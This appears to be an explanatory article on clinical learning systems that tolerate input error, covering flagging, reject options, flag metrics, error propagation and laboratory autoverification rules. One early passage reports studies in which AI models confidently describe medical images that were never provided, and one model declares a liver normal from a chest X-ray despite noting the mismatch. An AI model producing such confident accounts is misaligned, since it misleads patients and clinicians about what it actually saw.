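# Flagging unusual outputs from learning systems that tolerate input error, and routing them to automatic repair or human review

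## What input tolerance is and what can happen to an unusual output

A learning system is a computer program that derives its rule for turning inputs into outputs from examples (the training data) instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. Hospitals use learning systems to estimate a patient's risk of dying, help read X-rays and sort injury reports into categories. The input data usually have flaws, such as readings from a loose sensor, a blood test that is two days old or an empty field on a form. Developers therefore build many of these systems to produce an output anyway. A system's *input tolerance* is the kinds and amounts of input error for which its outputs have been shown to stay acceptable. Beyond that limit, the system usually keeps producing outputs, so a separate check must flag the suspect ones, and someone must decide beforehand what happens to them.

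Much of this tolerance comes from filling gaps in the input. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested models that use 48 hours of intensive-care records to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. For the neural-network models, the team's software replaced missing readings with the patient's most recent one or, if there was none, a value from the normal range, and marked which readings were filled in. Every patient then gets a score, but a patient whose blood sugar was never measured is entered as having normal blood sugar. For a stable patient, the filled-in value is probably close. For a patient whose blood sugar has been falling since the last test, the score is based on a healthier reading than the true one.

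### Why these failures are quiet

A payroll program that expects a number and receives a blank will normally stop with an error message, provided that a programmer wrote a check for this. A learning system has no such check by default. Training produces a mathematical function that assigns an answer to every input of the right format, so a system that diagnoses X-rays will also give a diagnosis for a picture of static. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe always making a prediction as both the key function of such models and a drawback. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, also contrast learning systems with ordinary software, noting that they tend to fail silently on unexpected inputs when one might hope for a warning.

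In the extreme case, the input is missing entirely. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about images in 20 categories, then put them to general-purpose AI models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Most did so in 90% to 100% of cases when the prompt included extra instructions of a kind common in model testing. The team also asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose a nonexistent picture, 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. The model often answered "normal" or refused, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered these answers. The most common diagnoses included melanoma and a heart attack needing immediate treatment.

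A patient whose skin photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a cancer warning. These models are no longer the newest, but some newer versions in the study did worse than their predecessors, so the problem may not go away on its own. A few lines of code outside the model could catch this particular fault by checking that a file has arrived.

Catching the wrong file is harder. In an example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers asked about a patient's liver but replaced the correct image with a chest X-ray. One model's written reasoning included the remark that a chest X-ray gives no detailed view of the liver, but the model still concluded that the liver appeared normal. Another version recognised the mismatch and changed its conclusion. This single example gives no rate, but it shows that a model's reasoning can include a correct remark about bad input without the remark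 affecting the answer.

### Unusual outputs and wrong outputs

An *unusual output* is one that breaks a rule, comes from a case unlike the training data, or is more uncertain than the system's outputs normally are. Such an output is worth checking, but it may still be right. Usual and unusual outputs can each be right or wrong, and blood testing has clear examples of all four combinations.

Most outputs are usual and right. A patient's potassium reads 4.0 yesterday and 4.1 today, and both figures are correct.

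An output can also look usual and be wrong. If a nurse labels a tube with the wrong patient's name and the blood is unremarkable, the analyser can measure it correctly and the report will look ordinary, but the results will be another person's. In *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025) give an estimate of about one such error in every 1,000 samples, which they consider probably too low because many go unreported. They expect their own archive of 799,721 samples to contain some unrecognised errors of this kind.

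An unusual output can be correct, such as a sudden fall in haemoglobin in a patient who is bleeding. Laboratories often hold a result that differs too much from the patient's previous one. This comparison dates from the 1970s and at first served mainly to catch errors such as mixed-up samples. Barcodes and automatic analysers have since made mix-ups rarer, and according to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* the comparison now seems more useful for spotting real changes in the patient. A flag on a real change is a *false flag*, meaning a flag on a correct output, but the person who reviews it may still learn something urgent. Croatian laboratory guidance, *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, excludes critical values from automatic release because a person should validate them and report them to the clinician at once.

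Intravenous fluid that gets into a blood sample can produce a similar jump, and the output is then both unusual and wrong. *Post-analytical laboratory work* lists this contamination, along with clotted and misidentified samples, among the faults that can cause an out-of-limits change. It gives a real change in the patient's condition as the alternative explanation. The size of the jump does not show which explanation is correct, so somebody has to check the sample, the chart or the patient.

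Whether an output counts as usual also depends on which value is checked. Pias and colleagues constructed test cases of severely ill patients, and the mortality models failed to recognise 66% of them. TechTarget's report on the study lists slow breathing and low blood sugar among the conditions that raised no alert. A low risk score is the most ordinary output for such a model, since about 87% of the patients in one of the datasets survived. A check on the breathing rate would therefore flag a case that a check on the score alone would miss. Because the cases were constructed, the 66% does not estimate how often the models would fail in clinical use, but it does reveal a weakness that an average over ordinary patients can hide.

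### Where an output can go

A *flag* is a mark that stops an output from going out as usual, and the *trigger* is the rule or score level that makes the system raise a flag. An output without a flag goes to *release*, and a flagged output can also be released once a check has cleared it, as when a technician confirms the bleeding patient's haemoglobin result.

*Automatic repair* is any correction of an input, an output or the model itself made without a person's approval. Filling in a missing reading with the previous one counts, although it happens so early and so routinely that few people would call it a repair. *Referral* sends the case to a person for a decision. *Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP System* describes a Canadian system that assigns codes to hospital injury reports and flags low-confidence cases for manual review. The reviewed cases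 also inform retraining. More elaborate systems choose the reviewer too. In learning to defer, a trained router weighs each outside expert's expected error and fee before it assigns the case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) contributes to this line of research.

The remaining route is *withholding*, in which the system gives no answer. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that audit patient records by answering questions such as whether a patient's kidneys failed within 48 hours of a CT scan. An agent can answer yes, no, or one of two "indeterminate" verdicts, one for lack of data and the other for medical ambiguity. A separate policy then accepts the finished audit or escalates it to a clinician, so withholding and referral can apply to the same case.

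The literature calls a model's ability to decline to answer a *reject option*. The idea goes back to Chow's (1957) work on machine reading of characters, which assigned weights to rejections as well as to errors and correct readings. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out an optimum rejection rule and the general relation between errors and rejections. The result assumes that the true probability of each possible answer is known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that it is usually unknown in real problems.

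The reason a system declines to answer affects where the case should go next. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the available inputs do not determine the answer, from novelty, where the case is too unlike the training data. If a case is ambiguous because a field is missing, such as a blood test result, running the test may resolve it, but more training examples with the same fields will not. A novel case may need a person who has seen something like it before.

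### Measuring a flag

A hypothetical clinical service produces 10,000 outputs a day, of which 200 are wrong. It flags 160 of the wrong outputs and 490 of the correct ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Released without a flag | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The 40 wrong outputs that went out without a flag are *missed errors*. Five measures follow from the counts.

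| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate: share of wrong outputs with a flag | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| False-flag rate: share of right outputs with a flag | 490 of 9,800 | 5% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 160 of 650 | about 25% |
| Coverage: share of outputs released without a flag | 9,350 of 10,000 | 93.5% |
| Error rate among released outputs | 40 of 9,350 | about 0.43% |

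About three in four flags fall on right outputs, even though only 5% of right outputs are flagged, because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. If the model improved until only 100 outputs a day were wrong, and the detection and false-flag rates stayed the same, the flag would fall on 80 wrong outputs and 495 right ones, so only about 14% of flags would be correct. The improvement in the model would therefore make the flag look less accurate to reviewers. The flag in the original service is still useful, because the 650 outputs it flags contain 160 errors, while 650 picked at random would contain about 13.

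The error rate among released outputs should be reported together with coverage. Without flagging, the rate would be 2%. An operator can lower it from 0.43% by flagging more outputs, but that means more repair or review work, and how much to flag depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Accuracy alone doesn't determine the tradeoff between error rate and coverage. Chatrath and colleagues compared two agent systems that were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of audits. To meet the same target of 76% reliability, they needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases respectively, which corresponds to coverage of about 61% and 70%. These figures come from one audit task under one review policy, but the general point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Coverage depends on how easily a check can find a system's errors as well as on how many errors it makes.

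A real operator does not start with the complete table. Reviewers fill in the flagged row as they work, but nobody has reviewed the outputs containing the 40 missed errors. Estimating how many errors were missed requires checking outputs that were not flagged, and the injury-coding system supports this by randomly selecting coded cases for manual verification. The work is slow when errors are rare, since a random sample of 500 released outputs from the invented service would contain about two wrong ones.

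### Calibration, unfamiliar cases and drift

*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In a well-calibrated system, about nine in ten of the outputs with 90% confidence are right. Systems in use can fall well short of this. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* recounts how Wong and colleagues externally validated a widely deployed model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found poor calibration and a high false-alarm rate.

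However, good calibration does not show which outputs are wrong. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) uses *silent failure* for a wrong prediction with a high confidence score, and notes that a perfectly calibrated classifier can still produce many of these. For example, if 1,000 outputs all have a confidence of 95% and 950 are right, the calibration is perfect, but the score cannot distinguish the 50 wrong outputs from the rest.

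An *unfamiliar case*, or out-of-distribution case, is one unlike the model's training data. In medicine, the patient may have a rare condition or come from a hospital with different equipment, or a broken sensor may have produced readings that no patient could have. Azizmalayeri (2026), in *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, found that predictions got worse for such patients in comparisons between intensive-care units and in estimates of the risk of falling.

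*Drift* is a change over time in the data, or in how the data relate to the right answer, that can make a model less accurate. A new disease can cause it, and *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* warns that such changes can outpace model updates. Suppose drift doubles the invented service's daily errors from 200 to 400 while its detection and false-flag rates hold. Missed errors also double, from 40 to 80 a day, but flags rise by less than a quarter, from 650 to 800. An operator could easily attribute that increase to a busy week.

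## Deciding how much input error to accept

One system may tolerate an input error that another cannot. A heart rate that is wrong by five beats a minute may barely change one model's output but push another's across an alarm level. To set a tolerance, a developer has to estimate the likely input errors, work out how they would change the output, and decide how much change is acceptable to the people who act on the output.

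### How input errors behave

*Random noise* makes readings scatter around the true value, while *bias* pushes them in one direction. *Lactate point-of-care testing for acidosis* reports both for two portable meters that measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Repeat readings of a control sample had a standard deviation of 5.5% of the average on one meter and 1.1% on the other. Compared with a reference analyser, the first meter read 5.3% low on average and the second 1.6% high. Averaging four independent readings would halve the first meter's noise, but the average would still be about 5.3% low. Subtracting a fixed amount does not always remove bias, because the bias can change with the amount of lactate in the blood. Meixner, Matzka and colleagues (2026) found this in a meter they tested for *Validation of a novel handheld lactate analyzer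 reveals concentration-dependent bias*.

A *stale value* was right when it was measured, but the patient may have changed since. Its error tends to grow with age, quickly for heart rate and slowly for body weight. A *missing value* has an error only once software fills it in, and that error is the difference between the substitute and the true value. Values are rarely missing at random, because clinicians order more tests for patients who worry them.

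*Gross slips*, such as a misplaced decimal point or a wrong unit, are rare and very large. The spread of ordinary readings does not indicate their size. Some also produce values that look possible. The meter in *Accuracy of a point-of-care blood lactate measurement device in a prehospital setting* measures from 0.3 to 20.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), so a lactate of 2.0 mistyped as 20 is still within its range.

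With *data from the wrong patient or sensor*, every number may be accurate, so a percentage limit can't catch the error. The check has to be on the patient or sensor label instead of the value.

The form of the tolerance depends on the kind of error. For noise and bias it is a range, such as plus or minus 10%, and for stale values it is a maximum age. For missing values it is a list of the inputs the model can do without. For slips and mix-ups it is zero, and the remaining decision is how to catch them.

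### Calculating the effect on the output

Suppose that a hospital uses this invented model to estimate a patient's risk of deteriorating:

log-odds of risk = −5 + 0.04 × heart rate + 0.5 × lactate

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the risk to one minus the risk, so a log-odds of 0 means a risk of 0.50. A patient with a heart rate of 100 and a lactate of 2.0 has a log-odds of −5 + 4 + 1 = 0. The heart-rate readings have a standard deviation of 3 beats per minute, and the lactate readings have a standard deviation of 0.2 mmol/L.

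The *linear formula* combines these errors to approximate the variance of the output (its standard deviation squared). It adds the input variances, each multiplied by the square of the model's sensitivity to that input. Sensitivity is how far the output moves when the input rises by one unit, and *Theory of random measurement errors* uses its square as the weight on each input's variance.

| Input | Sensitivity | Standard deviation | Contribution to variance |
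|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.04 | 3 | 0.0144 |
| Lactate | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0100 |
| Total | | | 0.0244 |

The standard deviation of the log-odds is the square root of 0.0244, or about 0.156. A range of two standard deviations either way corresponds to a risk between about 0.42 and 0.58. If the hospital's alarm level is 0.55 (a log-odds of 0.20) and the errors follow a bell curve, ordinary error will push this patient's estimated risk above that level about 10% of the time.

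The table also shows that improving the heart-rate measurement would help more than improving the lactate measurement. Lactate has the larger sensitivity, but heart rate contributes more of the variance because its readings vary more. Halving the heart-rate error would cut false crossings from 10% to about 4%, while halving the lactate error would cut them only to about 6%.

The formula is reliable only when the errors are small enough that the model is approximately linear over their range. This simple version also requires the errors to be independent. *Translating Radiometric Requirements for Satellite Sensors to Match International Standards* gives a fuller version, with an extra term for each pair of inputs whose errors are correlated. If the heart-rate and lactate errors always rose and fell together, the standard deviation would be 0.22 instead of 0.156, and the patient would cross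 the alarm level about 18% of the time. This is unlikely because heart rate and lactate come from different devices, but two results from the same badly handled blood sample can easily be wrong together. The output of a model built from decision trees is flat between thresholds and jumps at each one, so the calculated sensitivity is usually zero even when a tiny error would change the answer.

The formula fails badly for the mistyped lactate. With a lactate of 20, the log-odds is 9 and the risk is 0.9999, but extending a straight line from the original risk of 0.50 would give an impossible risk of 2.75. Applying the formula at the mistyped value is no better. The risk curve is almost flat there, so the calculated standard deviation of the risk is about 0.00002 and the output looks almost certain. High confidence therefore doesn't show that the input is correct, and if the hospital released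 its most confident outputs without review, this one would be among them.

*Repeated runs* avoid the straight-line assumption. The developer makes thousands of copies of a patient's record, adds a random error to each input, runs the model on every copy and looks at the spread of outputs. Statisticians call this the Monte Carlo method, and *Evaluation of measurement data* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, 2008) is the international guidance on it. For the invented patient, 10,000 runs would produce about 1,000 alarms, or 10%. With only 100 runs, the estimate could easily come out at 4% or 16%.

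The answer is reliable only if the errors that the developer adds resemble real ones. If one lactate value in 1,000 is mistyped but the developer draws errors only from a narrow bell curve, more runs will not show how typing errors affect the model. Changing each input separately can also create impossible patients, such as one whose diastolic blood pressure is above the systolic, and the model's behaviour on them is weak evidence of its behaviour on real patients.

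*Worst-case bounds* use limits on the errors instead of probabilities. Suppose heart rate is never wrong by more than 6 beats per minute, and lactate never by more than 0.4 mmol/L. If both errors push the same way, the log-odds moves by at most 0.24 + 0.20 = 0.44, so the risk lies between about 0.39 and 0.61. This range is wider than the earlier one because it allows for both errors reaching their limits at once, however rarely that happens, but it holds whether or not the errors are correlated.

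The bounds are most useful for finding patients whose alarm status cannot be changed by input error within the limits. In this model, the alarm level is 0.55, and such error cannot move a calculated risk across that level if the risk is below about 0.44 or above about 0.65. Between those figures, the decision could depend on measurement error.

With two inputs and a simple formula, a developer can check just the four combinations of extreme values. Forty inputs have about a trillion such combinations, and a neural network's output may be highest at input values between the extremes. Software can calculate bounds guaranteed to contain the true range of outputs, but for a large network they may be too wide to use. The guarantee also fails if any input falls outside its limit. Widening the lactate limit to include a mistyped 20 would restore the guarantee, but the upper bound for this patient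 would then be above 0.9999, which rules out almost nothing.

### Discounting old measurements

None of these calculations accounts for the age of a measurement unless the developer first estimates how fast each measurement goes out of date. COMPOSER, a neural-network model that predicts sepsis 4 to 48 hours ahead, learns something close to this rate from its training data. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model keeps using the last available value of each vital sign or blood test but gives that value less weight over time.

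The software first standardises each value by subtracting the average in the training data and dividing by the standard deviation. An average result becomes 0, and a result two standard deviations above average becomes 2. It then multiplies the standardised value by a weight:

weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α² × hours since measurement / 24)))

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. A new measurement has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the measurement ages. A larger α makes the weight fall faster. The value of α starts at 1 for every variable and changes during training. Because the formula squares α, training can never make the weight rise with age.

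| Age of measurement | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 hours | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| 24 hours | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 48 hours | 0.76 | 0.24 | less than 0.01 |

With α = 1, a lactate that was two standard deviations above average a day ago enters the network as about 1.08 standard deviations above average. The discount pulls old values towards the training data's average, which is reasonable if an abnormal result has probably begun to return to normal. If the patient's lactate is still high, the discount understates it. If yesterday's result was average and the patient has since become much worse, the discount has no effect, because the value is already 0.

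Shashikumar and colleagues avoided giving the network the age of each measurement directly. How often patients are tested depends on hospital routine as well as on how ill they are, and a model that learned one hospital's routine might do worse elsewhere. The weight depends on how recent a measurement is, not on its accuracy, so if a nurse mistypes a new lactate result as 20, it still gets a weight of almost 1.

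### Using an official limit

For ordinary measurement error, a developer can often start from a limit that laboratories already have to meet. For example, the German Medical Association's guideline for medical laboratories, in Deutsches Ärzteblatt (2023), allows a lactate measurement to differ from a control sample's target value by up to 11.0% when the target is between 1 and 10 mmol/L. In external comparisons, where laboratories test samples sent by an outside body, the limit is 18.0%.

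At a lactate of 2.0 mmol/L, the German limit of ±11% is ±0.22 mmol/L. If the heart rate is exact, an error within this limit keeps the invented patient's risk between about 0.47 and 0.53, well below the alarm level. The example analyser, with a standard deviation of 0.2 mmol/L, would exceed the limit on about 27% of control measurements, so a laboratory that meets the standard should have less measurement noise.

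The same percentage error can change the risk more when lactate is higher. A patient with a heart rate of 75 and a lactate of 4.0 also has a risk of 0.50, but an 11% error in lactate is 0.44 mmol/L and can raise the risk to about 0.555, just over the alarm level. An official limit is only a starting point, and the developer still has to test how errors of that size affect the model's output across the range of patients.

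American limits avoid a related problem at low concentrations, where a percentage limit can demand more precision than is technically feasible or than patients need (Department of Health and Human Services, 2022). The rules in the Federal Register (2022) allow a glucose result to be wrong by 8% or 6 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), whichever is greater. Below 75 mg/dL the fixed amount is greater, so a result of 50 mg/dL may be wrong by 12%. The rules have no limit for lactate. *Longitudinal Sigma-Metric Profiling of Two Clinical Chemistry Platforms* also cautions that the American limits are regulatory thresholds and are not based on data about how much a healthy person's results naturally vary. Regulators also did not base them on how much error any particular prediction model can tolerate.

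Control samples also don't capture what happens to a patient's blood before it reaches the analyser. In *Stability of arterial blood gas samples after delayed analysis and mechanical stress*, Gutermuth, Ihmsen and colleagues (2025) tested blood from 240 intensive-care patients immediately, then again after keeping each syringe at room temperature for an hour, dropping it ten times from table height and shaking it ten times. Lactate rose by 0.609 mmol/L on average, because blood cells keep producing it in the syringe. Only 0.4% of the second lactate results were within 11% of the first, whereas 98.8% of the second glucose results were within the German limit for glucose.

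The team deliberately made the treatment harsher than normal, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the delay and the shaking. But it shows that an analyser can meet its accuracy standard while the model receives a badly wrong number. Adding 0.609 to the invented patient's lactate raises the risk from 0.50 to about 0.58. With ordinary noise added, about three in four such patients would set off the alarm, compared with one in ten without the bias. The glucose result also shows why a single time limit for all blood tests would be too strict for some or too loose for others.

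### Writing the conditions for use

A tolerance is of little use if it exists only in a developer's calculations. *Conditions for use* turn it into a written list that hospital staff and software can check. For the invented model, the list could look like this:

| Subject | Condition | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Adult in intensive care | Admission record |
| Identity | Same patient on the monitor, blood sample and record | Barcode scan |
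| Heart rate | Standard deviation of error no more than 3 beats per minute; reading no more than 5 minutes old | Regular equipment test; time stamp |
| Lactate accuracy | Within ±11% on control samples from 1 to 10 mmol/L | Control sample every shift |
| Lactate handling | Analysis within 15 minutes of taking the blood | Two time stamps |
| Lactate age | No more than 4 hours old | Time stamp |
| Missing data | No risk score unless both inputs are present | Software check |
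| Data entry | Direct transfer from the analyser, or two people enter the value separately | Record of how the value arrived |

The 15 minutes is the strict end of the 15-to-30-minute range that Gutermuth and colleagues report as laboratory advice. The four-hour limit is only a placeholder. To replace it, the hospital would compare pairs of lactate results from the same patients and find how old the first can be before using it instead of the second often changes the alarm decision. Lactate values above 10 need their own rule because they are outside the range of the German limit. Very ill patients can have such values, so discarding them would remove some of the cases that matter most.

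Some of these checks, such as those on age and missing data, work on every case. But the software cannot measure the error in a particular reading. For accuracy, it relies on the latest equipment test, so a fault that begins just after one test can affect many patients before the next.

The list should also state the result the conditions are meant to ensure, for example that measurement noise will change the alarm decision for no more than 10% of patients with a true risk of 0.50. The limits are provisional until the hospital tests them by adding errors up to those limits to past records and counting the changed alarms. If those patients' outcomes are known, the hospital can also measure how many more deteriorating patients the model misses with the added errors.

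The conditions for using a model also depend on which patients it was evaluated on. Shashikumar and colleagues studied adults in emergency departments and intensive care. They started predictions two hours into an emergency visit and four hours into an intensive-care stay, and left out patients who had no heart-rate or blood-pressure measurement by then. They say the model is not optimised for ordinary wards. A hospital that used it there, or on a patient with no recorded heart rate, would be relying on results from a different group of patients.

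Written conditions cannot list every unusual combination of values. COMPOSER therefore also compares each case statistically with examples from its training data and gives no prediction when the case is too different.

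## Checking an output against limits, earlier results and related values

Comparing a case with the training data requires access to those data and some statistics. Clinical laboratories use simpler checks to decide whether to release a blood test result. In *autoverification*, software checks each result against a list of rules, releases it if it passes them all, and otherwise holds it for a specialist. People write these rules by hand rather than training them, though they may set the limits from past results. The rules work the same way whether a number comes from a blood analyser or a neural network.

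### The order of the checks

The table lists the usual laboratory checks alongside rules a hospital could write for the invented model that estimates a patient's risk from heart rate and lactate.

| Check | Laboratory rule: hold the result if | Rule for the risk model: hold the score if |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument warnings and quality control | The analyser reports a fault or misreads a control sample | The software gives a new answer for a stored test patient |
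| Sample condition | The blood has clotted or its red cells have burst | An input is too old or the patient labels differ |
| Measurable range | The value is outside what the analyser can measure | Lactate is outside the meter's range |
| Plausible limits | The value is unusual for this laboratory's patients | The risk is above 0.99 |
| Critical value | The patient may need urgent treatment | The risk calls for immediate help |
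| Change since the last result (*delta check*) | Sodium has changed by more than 5% | The risk has jumped from 0.50 to 0.9999 in an hour |
| Agreement between related values | One part of a total is larger than the total | The 24-hour risk is higher than the 48-hour risk |

*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes rules of all these types for about 60 tests at a Turkish university hospital. The software there applies all the rules at once and shows the specialist which rule a held result broke. A person must also check any repeat of a held test, even if the new value looks normal. Other laboratories apply the rules in sequence, starting with quality control because a faulty analyser makes the later comparisons unreliable.

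The order of the checks can change which results a person sees. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*, tested a system in which patients with an earlier result skip the ordinary limit check, although a wider limit for extreme values still applies. The system therefore doesn't flag a patient with long-standing kidney disease, whose blood tests are always abnormal, at every visit. Because these patients skip the ordinary limit check, the delta check, which compares the new result with the earlier one, has to catch more of the errors.

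Holding a critical value can delay urgent treatment. In Çinpolat's laboratory, staff notify the clinician first and verify the result afterwards. The same order makes sense for a very high risk score, since clinicians can't respond to a score that is still waiting for review.

Agreement rules can be written to catch one particular mistake. Some blood tubes contain EDTA, a preservative that usually comes as a potassium salt and binds calcium and magnesium. EDTA that gets into the wrong tube raises measured potassium and lowers calcium. Çinpolat's software therefore holds any potassium result above 7 mmol/L that comes with low calcium, low magnesium or a low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase. A second rule is meant to catch samples that sat too long before analysis, in which blood cells have used up glucose and leaked potassium.

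Hand-written rules also contain mistakes. In *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe having laboratory staff check 833 rules on real reports before the software could use them. They deleted 51. Human error accounted for 63% of the failures. In one case, a letter in the wrong case stopped a warning from appearing. A broken rule that never fires looks the same as a working rule with nothing to catch, so each rule needs a test case that should trigger it.

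### How large a change is suspicious

A common limit for a delta check is the *reference change value*, the largest difference that chance would normally produce between two results from a stable patient. It combines two sources of variation. The analyser gives slightly different readings of the same sample (analytical variation, CV_A), and the level in the patient's blood varies from day to day (biological variation, CV_I). Both are standard deviations expressed as a percentage of the average.

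If the two sources are independent, the variance of one result is CV_A² + CV_I². The difference between two independent results has twice that variance, so its standard deviation is √2 × √(CV_A² + CV_I²). Multiplying by Z, the number of standard deviations that covers the chosen share of chance differences, gives the limit:

reference change value = Z × √2 × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

Z is 1.96 for 95% of differences and 2.58 for 99%. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing*, used the 99% level for HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over two to three months. Their analytical variation was 2% and the published biological variation was 1.2%, so the limit is 2.58 × 1.414 × √(2² + 1.2²), or 8.5%.

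The same reasoning applies to a model's output. Measurement noise gave the invented patient's log-odds a standard deviation of 0.156. Two log-odds scores from a stable patient would differ by less than 1.96 × 1.414 × 0.156, or about 0.43, in 95% of cases. Starting from a risk of 0.50, noise alone would rarely push the next risk estimate above 0.61. A real limit would need to be wider, because heart rate and lactate also vary naturally.

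The formula keeps false flags rare only if patients are stable, and hospital patients often are not. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* tested the 99% limits on 491,699 pairs of inpatient results. If chance were the only cause of change, the limits would have flagged about 1% of pairs. They flagged 35% of pairs for glucose and 8% for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. Meals, insulin and intravenous fluids all change glucose levels, and measurements of biological variation in healthy people do not account for these effects. Ignoring pairs in which both results were normal cut the flag rate for cholesterol from 13.2% to 2.3% but hardly changed the rate for glucose.

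### Percentage limits and absolute limits

HbA1c is a percentage (the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached), so a limit of 8.5% of the earlier value is easy to confuse with a limit in percentage points. Gao and colleagues also tried an absolute limit of 0.5 percentage points, and a change can exceed either limit without exceeding the other.

| Earlier HbA1c | Current HbA1c | Difference in points | Relative change | Limit of 8.5% | Limit of 0.5 points |
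|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 10.7 | 0.7 | 7.0% | Pass | Hold |
| 4.6 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 8.7% | Hold | Pass |

The 0.5-point and 8.5% limits are equal when the earlier value is about 5.9. Above that, the 0.5-point limit is stricter. In the validation data, 1,618 patients had a change of more than 0.5 points that was still within 8.5%, and 82% of them had diabetes or prediabetes. Gao and colleagues preferred the percentage limit because values naturally vary more in such patients. Their data do not show how many of the 1,618 results were wrong.

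Croatian guidance recommends absolute limits for substances that the body keeps within a narrow range, such as sodium, and percentage limits for enzymes, which can change several-fold. A laboratory can also combine the two. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts a low result that exceeds the percentage limit if the absolute change is small. For thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), the limits are 62% and 0.31 units. A fall from 0.45 to 0.16 is a 64% change but only 0.29 units, so the system accepts it.

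Risk scores have the same difficulty. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the risk but adds only one percentage point, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 adds ten points but increases the risk by only a fifth. Limiting the change in log-odds is one compromise, but the hospital still has to decide which changes would alter treatment.

### Choosing which tests to compare

A delta check on the wrong test can miss a sample mix-up. Creatinine varies little within one person but a lot between people, so somebody else's blood will probably produce a visible jump. The *index of individuality* is the variation within a person divided by the variation between people. The *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* favour tests with an index below 0.6, and give values of 0.27 for creatinine and 0.74 for potassium.

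Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, tried delta limits on 43 real faulty reports from a Barcelona hospital. Intravenous fluid had contaminated 31 of the samples, and the other 12 carried the wrong patient's label. Creatinine flagged 10 of the 12 labelling errors and potassium flagged 6. Glucose flagged 3 of them, but 21 of the 31 contaminated samples. No single test caught more than 64% of the faulty reports that included it, but potassium, albumin, creatinine, glucose and haemoglobin together caught all 43.

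That perfect result is weak evidence because laboratory staff had already noticed all of these errors, and the researchers chose the five tests using the same 43 reports they used to measure success. Combining tests also adds false flags. The team set each limit to flag the 10% of results with the largest rises and falls, so if the five tests varied independently, about 41% of ordinary reports would break at least one limit.

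### What the HbA1c rules stopped

Gao and colleagues built four rule systems for HbA1c, pairing each of the two delta limits with each of two ways of comparing HbA1c and fasting glucose, and ran them on 47,887 validation samples. The first comparison used the diagnostic thresholds for diabetes and held any result where only one of the two tests was in the diabetic range. In the data used to build the rules, 13.2% of results failed this comparison, mostly by narrow margins. The second used the usual range of glucose at each level of HbA1c in the hospital's records. For an HbA1c between 8% and 9%, for example, it accepted any glucose from 4.1 to 15.7 mmol/L.

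The system with the 8.5% delta limit and the glucose spread passed the most samples, 83.7%.

| Rule | Share of samples stopped |
|---|---|
| Analyser warnings | 0.33% |
| Change of more than 8.5% | 1.09% |
| HbA1c outside 4.5% to 7.5% | 0.87% |
| Disagreement with glucose | 14.15% |

These shares add up to 16.44%, slightly more than the pass rate implies. About one in ten results in the data behind the rules was above 7.5%, so the limit check should have stopped far more than 0.87%. The glucose comparison stopped only about 4% of those earlier results, compared with 14% in the validation, possibly because roughly 14% of the validation samples had no matching glucose result. If the software treated a missing glucose result as a failed comparison, most of these holds came from missing data rather than disagreeing results.

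Experienced staff reviewed the samples the system held, but not the 40,000 or so it passed, so the study gives no estimate of missed errors.

### Pass rates in thyroid and chemistry testing

In a five-day trial, the thyroid team's rules passed 4,540 of 5,913 specimens. Two senior technologists reread the results for a random 151 of the passed specimens and found none that they would have held. Finding none in 151 is still compatible with a true rate of about 2% of passed specimens that should have been held. At that rate, the 43,224 specimens that the system passed in the following three months would include more than 800 that a technologist would have held.

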